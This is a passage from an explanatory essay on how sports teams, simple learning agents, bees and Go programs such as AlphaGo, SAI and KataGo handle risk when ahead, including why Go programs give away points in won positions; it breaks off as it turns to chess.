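Clauset and colleagues treated the score difference as a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. They call a lead "safe" if the score never becomes level again. For two equal teams,

chance that a lead is safe = erf(z), where z = L ÷ √(4Dτ).

Here L is the lead, τ is the number of seconds left, and D measures how quickly the score difference tends to spread out. For the NBA, D is 0.0391. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as z grows.

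A basketball team leads by 10 points with 472 seconds, or just under eight minutes, left. The square root of 4 × 0.0391 × 472 is about 8.6, so z is 10/8.6, or about 1.16. Since erf(1.16) is about 0.90, the opponent has about a 10% chance of drawing level. If it does, each team wins about half the time, so the leader loses about one in twenty games from this position even if nobody tires, relaxes or changes tactics.

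By the same method, a one-goal lead in the NHL is 90% safe with about four minutes left, and a two-goal lead with about 16 minutes left. These figures contradict the saying that a two-goal lead is the worst lead in hockey. McCurdy does find some truth in the saying, because a team that halves a two-goal deficit in the second period then attacks noticeably better.

The researchers compared the formula with about 40,000 real games. It overstated the safety of NBA leads by at most 6.2 percentage points and was also accurate for hockey. In American football, small leads were safer than it predicted, perhaps because the leader was often the better team. These results make it unlikely that being ahead hurts a team much, but they can't rule out a small effect. Leaders are better than their opponents on average, so they should keep their leads more often than a formula for equal teams predicts, and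 this could hide a small harm from being ahead.

### When a favourite should give up points

Skinner's ratio Z is the expected final margin divided by its standard deviation. A favourite should accept a smaller expected margin only if doing so raises Z, which happens when the standard deviation falls by a larger percentage than the margin does.

Skinner applies this to deliberate fouling in basketball. A foul is illegal contact with an opponent, who may then get two free throws, which are unguarded shots worth one point each. In Skinner's example, the leading team makes 55% of its two-point shots, while its opponent makes 50% of its two-point shots and 55% of its free throws. Fouling raises the opponent's average from 1.0 to 1.1 points per possession but cuts the variance of its scoring by half. With ten possessions left for each team, the rule gives these results:

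| Lead and tactic | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points, defend normally | 9 | 4.5 | 97.8% |
| 8 points, foul | 8 | 3.9 | 98.1% |
| 4 points, defend normally | 5 | 4.5 | 86.9% |
| 4 points, foul | 4 | 3.9 | 85.0% |

When a team leads by 8 points, fouling lowers the margin by 11% and the standard deviation by 14%, so it helps slightly. When the lead is 4 points, fouling lowers the margin by 20% and the standard deviation by the same 14%, so it hurts.

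The case for fouling is stronger when a team is three points ahead in the last few seconds. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) reports a 2006 analysis by Annis, which found that the leader should generally foul at once instead of risking a three-point shot. If the opponent would make the three-point shot 30% of the time and each free throw 75% of the time, fouling concedes 1.5 points on average instead of 0.9. But a three-point shot would tie the game, while two free throws would leave the leader one point ahead. The opponent's main hope would be to miss the second free throw on purpose, recover the ball and score again.

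A team's best tactics can depend on its strength as well as the score. Skinner shows that a weaker team should use up the clock when it is ahead, and sometimes even when it is slightly behind, because a shorter game gives the stronger team less time to pull away.

NBA players follow this logic only partly. Skinner and Goldman cite a study by Goldman and Rao that measured risk-taking by three-point shots. Players correctly took more risk when behind, but they also took more when far ahead, when they should have taken less. This is excess risk if it lowers the chance of winning at all, though with a very large lead the reduction is probably tiny.

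### Narrow leads at half-time

*Can Losing Lead to Winning?* (Berger and Pope, 2009), an early version of Berger and Pope's 2011 paper, covers more than 18,000 NBA games and 45,000 college games. In the college games, teams that were slightly behind at half-time won only about two percentage points more often than expected. That effect is smaller than the usual advantage of being ahead. Each extra point at half-time raises a basketball team's chance of winning by about four percentage points, so a team one point ahead should win about eight percentage points more often than a team one point behind.

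The NBA effect, about six percentage points in this version, cancels most of the usual benefit of a one-point lead but doesn't make trailing much better than leading. In his blog post *You can't win for losing*, Andrew Gelman interprets the NBA data as showing that being one point ahead was no better than being one point behind. In college games, it seemed better to be ahead.

The table breaks down the results of the later test by Klein Teeselink and colleagues. A positive number means that being slightly behind at half-time raised the chance of winning.

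| Matches | Number | Effect in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| NBA, seasons in the original study | 17,535 | 8.3 (1.6 to 15.0) |
| NBA, other seasons | 17,001 | 0.9 (−5.6 to 7.4) |
| College basketball, original seasons | 40,216 | 2.1 (−2.4 to 6.7) |
| College basketball, later seasons | 53,751 | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.0) |
| Women's professional basketball | 4,499 | 6.0 (−8.4 to 20.4) |
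| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 (−7.0 to 2.5) |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 (−9.3 to 9.1) |
| Rugby | 13,085 | 3.6 (−4.2 to 11.4) |
| All matches | 185,268 | 1.2 (−0.8 to 3.3) |

Most of these intervals are wide, so a single result near zero is weak evidence against an effect. The two NBA estimates are not clearly different from each other, and the combined NBA data give a significant effect of 5.0 points. The evidence against a general effect comes from all the samples together. If the true effect were 5.8 points everywhere, there would be only a 1.7% chance of finding no significant effect in any of the new samples. The researchers also found no significant effect on who won the third quarter, when any extra motivation from half-time should be strongest.

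Pipke suggests that the effect faded in the modern NBA because leading teams learned to counter their opponents' extra effort. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the original estimate was too high by chance.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues left out low-scoring sports, partly because a team even one goal down is much less likely to recover and may be discouraged instead of motivated. Their results therefore provide little evidence about hockey or soccer.

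### Soccer leaders and three points for a win

Soccer offers a useful test because many leagues changed the number of points awarded for a win. To encourage attacking play, they raised it from two to three, while a draw still earned one. The change also gave leading teams more reason to defend, because a leader that concedes a late equaliser now loses two points instead of one.

Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the change in Spain in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005). They compared teams' league matches with their matches in a competition where the incentives had not changed. After the reform, teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Teams attacked more overall, but they also did more to disrupt their opponents, and total scoring did not rise.

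The rule change is better evidence than a simple comparison of leading and trailing teams, because it applied to everyone at once. Leading teams defended more when they had more to lose by giving up a lead, which suggests that they defend at least partly in response to incentives and not just because they lose their nerve. It doesn't show that they defended the right amount.

### Trailing teams can be too cautious as well

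A hockey team that is losing near the end of a game can pull its goalkeeper to add an extra attacker. This makes the team more likely to score but much more likely to concede. Merritt and Clauset found that the scoring rate at the end of NHL games rises to more than three times its average, and suggest this tactic may be part of the reason.

Suppose a hockey team is one goal down with a minute left. If it keeps its goalkeeper on the ice, it has a 4% chance of scoring and a 4% chance of conceding. If it pulls the goalkeeper, those chances rise to 11% and 23%. It should pull the goalkeeper, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. With more time left, conceding a second goal does more harm, because the team might still have recovered from a one-goal deficit.

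*Pulling the Goalie* (2018), by Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown, calculates that a hockey team one goal down should replace its goalie with an extra attacker with about six minutes left. Coaches usually waited until the last minute or two. They were too cautious while losing, so having a lead can't be the cause. Leading teams in hockey and soccer do defend more, but the evidence doesn't show that this loses them games overall. The clearest mistake by leaders in these sports is the extra risk that NBA players take when they are far ahead.

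## Simple learning agents that come to avoid risk

A simple learning program can come to avoid a risky option that would earn it more reward on average, even if nothing in its reward penalises risk. It learns only from the options it chooses, so if it abandons the risky option after a bad result, it never gets the further results that would show the option was better.

James March showed in simulations in 1996 that simple learning agents can come to avoid risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

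### A good gamble that most learners abandon

Suppose a learner chooses in every round between a safe option that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +1.2 or −1 with equal chance. The gamble gives 0.1 on average, so always taking it maximizes the average reward. The learner tries the gamble first but judges it only by its most recent reward, so it abandons the gamble after the first loss. The chance of five tries without a loss is 1/32, or about 3%, so about 97% of learners will have abandoned the gamble by then.

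On average, a learner wins once before its first loss, so it earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 in total, however long the game lasts. A learner that took the gamble 100 times would earn 10 on average. The learner that stops after its first loss is too cautious, even though its reward is simply the payoff.

The same habit can also make a learner too bold. Suppose the gamble gains 1 in 95% of rounds and loses 30 in the rest, for an average loss of 0.55. After ten tries, about 60% of learners have not seen a loss and are still gambling. This kind of learner sticks with bad gambles like this one because they rarely lose, though it avoids good gambles that lose often.

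### What weakens the effect

Averaging helps a little. If the learner drops the gamble only when the average of all its payoffs falls below zero, it may keep gambling after a loss that follows a win. About 69% of learners then drop the gamble within five tries, compared with 97% without averaging. But half of all learners still drop it after one try because their first payoff was a loss, and about 87% drop it eventually. Averaging works much better if the learner has to keep trying before it decides. After 100 tries, only about 18% of learners have a negative average.

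Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that some bias remains even if a learner only tries a disappointing option less often, rather than dropping it. In one example, an option's results average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positative, but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is −0.14 on average. If the first two results average +1, the ten further results bring the estimate down to about 0.17 on average, but if they average −1, the single further result only brings it up to about −0.67. The bias grows with the option's risk, so a standard deviation of 5 makes it five times as large. It shrinks as the learner collects more results.

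In Denrell's analysis, Bayesian learners, which combine each result with their prior knowledge in the mathematically correct way, estimate the option's value correctly on average. Most of them still underestimate it if good early results lead them to sample it more.

Learners that keep exploring sometimes retry options they have abandoned. Suppose the learner that judges by the last payoff retries the gamble in one round out of ten after dropping it. In the long run, it will take the gamble in about 18% of rounds instead of never. However, Denrell and March point out that such protections also keep learners on options that really are bad.

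Seeing the results of options not taken helps even more. If the learner can see what the gamble would have yielded, it will return to it after the next win, and about half of all learners will take the gamble in any round. If it also averages everything it sees, it will almost certainly settle on the gamble. Animals can get some of this information by watching each other. In *Evolution of social learning*, Arbilly, Motro and colleagues describe foragers that learn alone and come to avoid the best food patches because those patches often yield nothing, whereas foragers in a group can also learn from what others find.

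Caution can also be a side effect of correcting an agent's estimates. Learning programs tend to overestimate how good their actions are, so designers sometimes deliberately make the estimates pessimistic. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that this pessimism builds up from step to step and makes the agent more conservative in a task where it must reach a target without entering a danger zone.

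### Simulated bees that learn fast

Bumblebees prefer flowers with a reliable reward to flowers with a variable one. In an experiment by Leslie Real, every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 and the rest held none. Both colours held the same amount on average, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. Biologists often explain this by assuming that each extra drop is worth less to the bee than the one before.

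Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) found in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* that the assumption is unnecessary. They simulated bees whose learning rules evolved over 500 generations of 100 bees each. Bees that gathered more nectar were more likely to have offspring. The better flower colour varied between generations and switched partway through each bee's life, so bees had to learn quickly to succeed. In five of the ten runs, the bees evolved to learn quickly.

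The researchers then tested these bees on two flower types that both averaged 0.5 microlitres. One always held 0.5, and the other held 1 microlitre half the time and nothing otherwise. The bees consistently preferred the constant flower. This could have been because the constant flower was also the better one in the world where they evolved. But bees that evolved with only constant flowers, one type holding 0.8 and the other 0.3, also preferred the constant flower when they first met a variable one.

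The explanation lies in how fast the bees learned. After each visit, a bee updates its estimate roughly as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (nectar found − old estimate).

The evolved learning rate was about 0.8, so a single empty flower cuts the bee's estimate for the variable flower from 0.5 to 0.1. The bee then goes back to the constant flower, and while it stays there it learns nothing more about the variable one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall only to 0.45. Niv and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the preference for the constant flower exists at any learning rate above zero and grows as the rate rises.

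I would not call these bees over-cautious on this evidence. The two flowers gave the same average reward, so preferring the steadier one did not reduce what the bees collected in the test, and fast learning was useful when the flowers changed. The same preference would reduce their reward if the variable flower were slightly better.

### Agents with a risk level set in advance

Researchers can also deliberately give an agent an attitude to risk. In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for agents trained by self-play.

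During training, an agent predicts how much reward it will collect from its present position. After each step, it compares this prediction with the reward it received plus its prediction for the new position. The difference is a good or a bad surprise. Ordinary training gives both kinds the same weight, but Jiang and colleagues use a risk level, τ, between 0 and 1:

weighted surprise = τ × good surprise + (1 − τ) × bad surprise.

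At τ = 0.5, the agent is risk-neutral. At τ = 0.1, bad surprises count nine times as much as good ones.

For the gamble that pays +1.2 or −1, the agent's estimate settles at 2.2τ − 1. A risk-neutral agent values the gamble correctly at 0.1, while an agent with τ = 0.4 values it at −0.12 and turns it down. More experience would not change this choice, whereas the hot-stove learner would take the gamble if it had enough evidence.

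The researchers first tried the method in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a flag without stepping into water, while a strong wind often blew it off course. Agents with τ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest path, well away from the water, and agents with τ of 0.8 or 0.9 took the shortest, along the edge. With τ = 0.1, the agent was so cautious that it sometimes failed to reach the flag.

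In a simple volleyball game, a bold agent (τ = 0.9) stood further from the net and hit the ball low to spike it, while a cautious one (τ = 0.1) focused on keeping the ball in play. In a sumo game between simulated four-legged robots, a cautious agent (τ = 0.3) spread its legs, lowered its body and held its ground, while a bold one (τ = 0.7) kept attacking.

Jiang and colleagues then trained nine agents for each game, with τ from 0.1 to 0.9, and played every pair against each other 200 times. The more cautious agents did better in sumo, but no risk level was consistently best in volleyball. The volleyball agent with τ = 0.4 beat the one with τ = 0.2 in 97% of games, yet the agent with τ = 0.6 was roughly level with both. When the researchers let a group of agents adjust their risk levels by copying more successful agents, the levels settled between 0.2 and 0.4 in sumo and between 0.3 and 0.7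 in volleyball.

The risk-neutral agent did not win most often at sumo. It had learned to do well against earlier versions of itself, and a defensive stance may hold up better against unfamiliar opponents. Luck in individual training runs could partly explain the volleyball results, but the steady trend in sumo is harder to attribute to luck.

In a racing task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), agents trained with an aggressive reward attempted far more overtaking moves and finished in better positions than agents trained with a timid one. The aggressive agents also collided more and spent more time off the track. Whether a cautious style wins depends on the game, and neither experiment measured whether the agents changed their style once they were ahead.

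### A tennis program that rarely attacks

Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained a tennis agent that seems to have learned to play too cautiously. It won 98 to 100% of its simulated matches. It returned 93 to 95% of serves with a defensive block, compared with 20 to 30% for professional players, and more than 60% of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan attributes this "defensive bias" to the reward and the simplified simulation.

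The simulator's probabilities allow a rough check. Each kind of rally shot has a set chance of winning the point at once and a set chance of losing it at once; otherwise, the rally continues. The fourth column below shows how often a player would win the point by repeating the same shot, before adjustments for fatigue, the opponent's skill and long rallies.

| Rally shot | Wins at once | Loses at once | Wins the point if repeated | Share of agent's rally shots |
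|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 16% | 15% | 51.6% | 29–32% |
| Neutral | 9% | 7% | 56.3% | 7–8% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 13% | 51.9% | under 1% |
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 54.5% | 60–63% |

Lobbing is better than attacking but worse than the neutral shot, so it seems mildly over-cautious if the aim is to win points. But the reward also favors long rallies. The agent gets 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing it and 0.05 each time the rally continues. Lobbing throughout a rally earns about 0.50 on average and neutral play about 0.39, because lobs make the rally longer. Mohan also added a bonus for winning rallies of more than six shots.

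Blocking the return barely lowers the agent's chance of winning the point. If it lobs for the rest of the rally, it wins 55.4% of points after a block, 55.5% after a neutral return and 53.8% after an aggressive one. When serving, the same agent chose the flat wide serve about 90% of the time. That serve loses the point immediately more often than any other, but it also gives the best overall chance of winning. An agent that generally disliked risk would probably have served more safely.

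An early version of the agent, which received a penalty of 5 for each point it lost, blocked 87% of its returns. Mohan cut the penalty to 1 and added bonuses for aggressive play, but the final agent blocked even more often. This suggests that the heavy penalty was not the main reason for the blocking, although the simulator also changed during development, which makes the comparison less reliable.

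### Dislike of risk or a response to the score

Mohan's agent can see the score, but the published shot frequencies are averages over whole matches, so they don't show whether it plays more safely when ahead. Tennis is also a poor test of how an agent protects a lead. A point is won or lost with no margin, so if points don't affect each other, the best plan is to maximise the chance of winning each one, whatever the score. Fatigue complicates this only slightly.

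There seem to be no recent experiments outside Go, chess and poker that compare how cautious a trained agent is when it is ahead and when it is behind. The bidding agents in *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) respond to their position, since they never concede when they are one step behind. But they learned from records of human bidding, and this habit applies when they are behind, not when they are ahead.

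Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show in theory how an agent's caution can change with its position even though its goal stays the same. Their agents do not learn by trial and error but calculate the best plan. Each has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the task ends if the budget reaches zero. In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if total satisfaction runs out. The assistant can choose between three replies:

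| Reply | Possible results | Average | Average with 10 points and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When satisfaction is high, the assistant is risk-neutral and gives the moderate answer, which has the best average. With only 10 points and one round left, it gives the very detailed answer, because it can lose no more than those 10 points. It is most cautious when satisfaction is low but many rounds remain. It then asks for more detail, because it would lose all later rewards if the user left. The assistant doesn't become more cautious when it is ahead, as a soccer team does when extra goals late in a game are worth little, because every extra point is worth the same to it.

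Researchers would have to put the same agent in the same position with different scores to tell a general dislike of risk from caution caused by a lead. An agent that dislikes risk in general should play too safely whether it is ahead or behind. The volleyball agents would suit this test. Each side starts with five lives and loses one for each point it concedes, so Jiang and colleagues could start games at four lives to one and at one to four, then compare where the agents stand and how low they hit the ball.

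## Go programs that give away points when winning

In Go, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end of the game, and the higher score wins. White moves second and gets compensation points called komi, usually 7.5.

A Go program that is well ahead can give away many points and still win. The first programs to beat the best human players often did this, and their games remain the clearest example of slack moves.

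### Half-point wins

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. It won the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the experts watching did not think the game was close. Garlock (2017) reports in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* that the professional player Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf thought Ke Jie never had a real chance.

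After the game, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin, so it takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). This habit had not been visible in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol a year earlier, because every game ended in a resignation.

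In his video reviews of games AlphaGo played against itself, Redmond often found that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with about 20 moves left, then played inferior moves until it led by only half a point. It never gave away enough to lose. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2020) cites moves 210 and 214 of a game in Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo as documented cases of such moves.

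Leela Zero is an open-source program that copies the method of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play. In tests on a small 9×9 board, Leela Zero won all 200 games against a weaker program. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 of these games without knowing which program had played them, and found that Leela Zero had made inferior moves in nine.

### Why lost points stop counting

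These programs learn from a reward of 1 for any win and 0 for a loss. A neural network learns from many self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from any position. To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations and averages the network's estimates over the positions that each move leads to. Losing a point affects the choice only if it changes those averages.

Morandin and colleagues describe the chance of winning with a formula:

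win chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b(a + x)))

Here a is the margin the player can expect on the board, x is its bonus points, including komi, and b measures how reliable the estimate of that margin is. In an earlier paper, also titled *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues put the realistic range of b at about 0.01 to 10. On a 19×19 board, b is lowest at the start of a game, when the final margin is still very uncertain, and highest at the end, when a single point decides the winner.

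Suppose b is 0.5 and a careless move loses two points. The lead in this table is a + x, so it already includes komi.

| Position | Win chance before | Win chance after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 1 point | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| Ahead by 20 points | 99.995% | 99.988% | 0.008 |

The same mistake matters about 3,000 times less in the second position. A program with perfect estimates would still avoid it, because 99.995% is higher than 99.988%. But a neural network's estimates contain errors much larger than that difference, so the search can't reliably tell the two moves apart. It then tends to explore whichever moves the network suggests first.

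The formula also explains why a lead can shrink to half a point and then stop shrinking. If b is 10 near the end of the game and White leads by 4.5 points, losing two of them makes practically no difference to White's chance of winning. Losing two more, which cuts the lead from 2.5 to 0.5, lowers the chance by less than one percentage point. Another two-point mistake would lower it from over 99% to almost zero, a drop the program can easily detect.

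Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in a longer version of *SAI*, compare this to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the signal that should guide improvement becomes too small to use. The same happens to a player who is far behind, because every move then gives a win chance close to zero. A program that looks careless when winning may therefore also play poorly when losing, which matters in handicap games, where one side starts well behind.

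### Making the game look closer

One remedy, known as dynamic komi, is to change the komi in the program's calculations during the game. Petr Baudiš described this method in 2011. Some programs adjusted the komi whenever their estimated chance of winning left a range such as 40% to 60%. The real komi stays the same, but the program chooses its moves as if the game were close.

In the example above, a program that is 20 points ahead could give itself an imaginary penalty of 19 points. It would then treat its lead as one point, and a two-point mistake would again lower its estimated chance of winning by 24.5 percentage points. However, the program may also take risks that make sense in a close game but not in one it has nearly won. Morandin and colleagues write in their earlier paper that the first attempt to play with a variable bonus "gave unclear results".

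Their own program, SAI, is a version of Leela Zero that estimates a and b instead of a single win chance. Learning both requires games with many different leads, so the researchers sometimes restarted a self-play game from an uneven position and changed the komi to make it even. Either side could then still win, even though one was far ahead on the board.

SAI can also play for a larger margin by averaging its win chance over a range of penalties instead of using just one. In the mildest setting, the range runs from no penalty to one that would bring the win chance halfway to 50%. With a 20-point lead and b at 0.5, the penalties go up to about 18 points. A two-point mistake then lowers the average from 96.8% to 92.8%, a fall of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.008 without penalties. The average still includes the real score, so the program does not treat the game as completely even.

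### Safety, indifference or error

A program that wins narrowly may have given up points to make the win safer, or the size of its lead may not have affected its choice of moves. The program may also have made a real mistake that happened not to lose the game.

Hassabis's remark suggests the first explanation. Giving up points for safety can be correct, and it is the same trade the soccer team makes when it defends a late lead. Suppose a program leads by 5 points and b is 0.5, so its chance of winning is 92.4%. If it gives up 2 points to settle a dangerous fight, and this raises b to 1, its chance rises to 95.3%.

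Researchers can test this explanation with SAI, because the same network can play with or without aiming for a larger margin. Aiming for more points should make SAI lose more games if playing for a narrow win is safer, but not if the margin simply has no effect on which moves the program chooses.

Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks on the 9×9 board. Each network tried to increase its margin only when it estimated its chance of winning to be above 50%. The table shows the results with White, with the margin averaged over games won.

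| Setting | Wins against itself | Margin | Wins against a weaker network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win only | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Mild: penalties up to halfway to an even game | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| Medium: penalties up to an even game | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| Strong: penalties from halfway to an even game | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weaker network, the mild setting added about ten points to the average margin without reducing the number of wins. Giving up those points had not made the program measurably more likely to win, so indifference to the margin is a better explanation than caution for most of the narrow wins against this opponent. But each percentage comes from about 600 games, so the test could have missed a drop of around one percentage point.

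Against an equal opponent, the mild setting lowered White's win rate by 5 percentage points, so at least some of the points that SAI normally gives up in these games do seem to make it safer. When the researchers switched on the mild setting only above an estimated win chance of 70%, White's win rate fell by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and its average margin still rose by 7.6 points. Black's win rate did not fall significantly at either threshold.

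Trying to win by more can therefore be too risky against an equal opponent, even if it adds almost no risk against a weak one. When SAI played people, the researchers left the margin settings off because they wanted above all to win. SAI beat the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo in all three games, though it made some inferior moves in its matches against people.

The two amateur reviewers also judged 20 games that SAI, on its medium setting, won against the same weaker program that Leela Zero had played. They found no inferior moves by SAI in 18 of these games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's 20. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. But Leela Zero was much the stronger player, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI.

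This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the table is, because Leela Zero and SAI use different networks. The reviewers also saw only games the programs had won, which left out the 6 of 200 that SAI lost.

Researchers need to know a position's correct result to show that a program made a real error. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used endgame puzzles that a special program can solve exactly. They tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on positions that White wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so any White move that loses a point loses the game.

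Starting from a set of 126 positions taken from perfectly played games, KataGo beat an exact solver 90.8% of the time. It won every game from another, easier set. On 22 difficult textbook problems, its strong network found a winning move 73.6% of the time with a short search. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another, it estimated the chance of winning at below 40% for every move, although one of them won by force.

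These failures show that a half-point lead is less secure than it looks to a program that has misjudged the endgame. Extra points would protect the program against such errors. The failures don't show that slack moves lose 9% of games, because the researchers chose unusual puzzles and KataGo had not given away points to reach them. Programmers of older Go programs, which judged positions by playing out random games, reported that programs trained only to win sometimes gave away so many points that they lost unnecessarily.

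When KataGo estimated that it was far ahead, a specially trained opponent could also get it to pass too early and lose on the final count.

### Training on the margin alone

The most obvious way to prevent slack moves is to reward the program for its margin instead of for winning. Pasqualini and colleagues tried this in 2022 with Leela Zero Score, a version of Leela Zero trained on a 9×9 board. Its network predicted the final score difference, and its search chose moves by expected score. After each round of training, the new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their 400 games, so selection between networks still depended on wins rather than score.

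The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving after about 1.4 million self-play games. It then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and lost 14, including several in which it had been clearly ahead. In balanced positions, it repeatedly played for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. It lost every game against the second-weakest of the SAI networks that the researchers first chose for comparison.

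A simple example shows how a program that maximises its average margin can make this mistake. Suppose it can choose a safe move that certainly wins by half a point, or an attack that wins by 40.5 points 30% of the time and loses by 10.5 points otherwise. The attack has an average margin of

0.3 × 40.5 − 0.7 × 10.5 = +4.8 points.

The program will therefore attack, although this turns a certain win into a 70% chance of losing.

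Leela Zero Score's defeats may not all be due to its objective. It was weak compared with SAI, and a weak program misjudges attacks whatever its objective. The researchers trained only one such program, so a different training method might have produced a better one. Still, it tended to overreach in even positions, as expected of an agent that values every extra point equally.

### KataGo's capped score bonus

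KataGo combines the two aims. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced the program and gave it a small bonus for points in addition to the reward for winning. Wu wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. After the first two days of training, it valued a final result as

value = result + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((margin − expected margin) ÷ board width).

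The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The expected margin is the network's prediction at the start of each search, so the bonus depends on whether a move does better or worse than predicted. The arctangent curve is steepest near the expected margin and flattens on both sides. The bonus always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so even the narrowest win is worth more than any loss.

If the program that is 20 points ahead loses two of them on a full-sized board, its bonus falls by 0.027. Going from a certain loss to a certain win raises the value by 2, so this drop is equivalent to 1.3 percentage points of win chance, compared with 0.008 under the win-only reward. The true figure is somewhat smaller than 1.3 because KataGo averages the bonus over a range of possible final scores.

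The cap keeps the bonus from making wild attacks attractive. A gain of 100 points over the expected margin is 50 times as large as the two-point loss, but it is worth only about 18 percentage points of win chance. The next table applies the three objectives to the choice that misled the margin-only program, assuming a full-sized board and an expected margin of half a point.

| Objective | Value of the certain half-point win | Value of the attack | Choice |
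|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 1.00 | 0.30 | Certain win |
| Average margin | 0.5 | 4.8 | Attack |
| KataGo's formula | 1.00 | −0.41 | Certain win |

The bonus also helped KataGo learn. When Wu removed it in a shorter training run, leaving the program indifferent to the margin, the program improved more slowly. With a win-only reward, many moves in a decided position look equally good, so the search gives the network only vague guidance about which one to play. Wu found that the bonus made this guidance more precise. He tested this only up to the level of an expert amateur, so the benefit may differ for a stronger program.

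KataGo's later results show that a program can give some weight to the score and still play strongly. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. KataGo also had several other improvements, so the bonus doesn't account for all of its strength.

Programmers disagreed about how a score bonus affects a program's style. One argued that it would encourage more aggressive and dangerous play, because a program can gain many points by threatening to capture large groups of stones. Another replied that a small bonus makes a program more cautious, because the bonus is meant to make it keep the points it already has.

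KataGo's formula gives some support to the second programmer. Suppose the program is so far ahead that it will win either way, and one move has a 90% chance of losing two points and a 10% chance of gaining 18. On average, this move doesn't change the margin. The formula still scores it slightly below a safe move, because the curve flattens and gaining 18 points counts for less than nine times as much as losing two.

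But the formula does not always make KataGo risk-averse about points. If the chances are reversed, so that the program will probably gain two points but may lose 18, the formula slightly favours the gamble. KataGo therefore favours likely small gains over unlikely large ones, and it can accept a small chance of a large loss if the win is not in danger.

The first programmer's concern is more justified when a program gives the margin a lot of weight or faces an equal opponent. SAI won fewer games at its stronger settings, and Leela Zero Score attacked when it should have settled for a narrow lead. No one seems to have directly measured how much risk KataGo takes with and without its bonus, so the bonus's effect on style remains uncertain.

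Most of these programs are no longer current. AlphaGo's half-point win was in 2017, and Leela Zero's training ended in February 2021. KataGo is still in use and still considers the score. A forum thread, *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022), lists separate settings for the value of winning and the value of points, so users can change the balance. A mid-2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also implies that the program is meant to consider the margin, since it warns that a network for very large boards may not maximise the score reliably when the board is nearly 40 or more lines wide.

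The bonus may not have removed all of KataGo's indifference. In 125 of their endgame positions, Husna and Müller could identify the move that gained the most in its own part of the board. KataGo chose that move only 85.0% of the time, although it chose a move that kept the best possible result 97.6% of the time. They suggest that KataGo looks for any win and gives less weight to small differences between moves. However, the less valuable moves also kept the best possible result, so KataGo would have lost no points by playing them against a perfect opponent.

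## Chess programs in won positions

Go programs that gave away points usually still won, so ignoring the margin seemed to do them little harm. Chess allows a stricter test because programmers have computed endgame tablebases, which list the result under perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In these positions, researchers can see exactly when a program turns a win into a draw.

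The obvious program to test is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess version of Leela Zero that learns and searches in the same way.

### Long routes to checkmate

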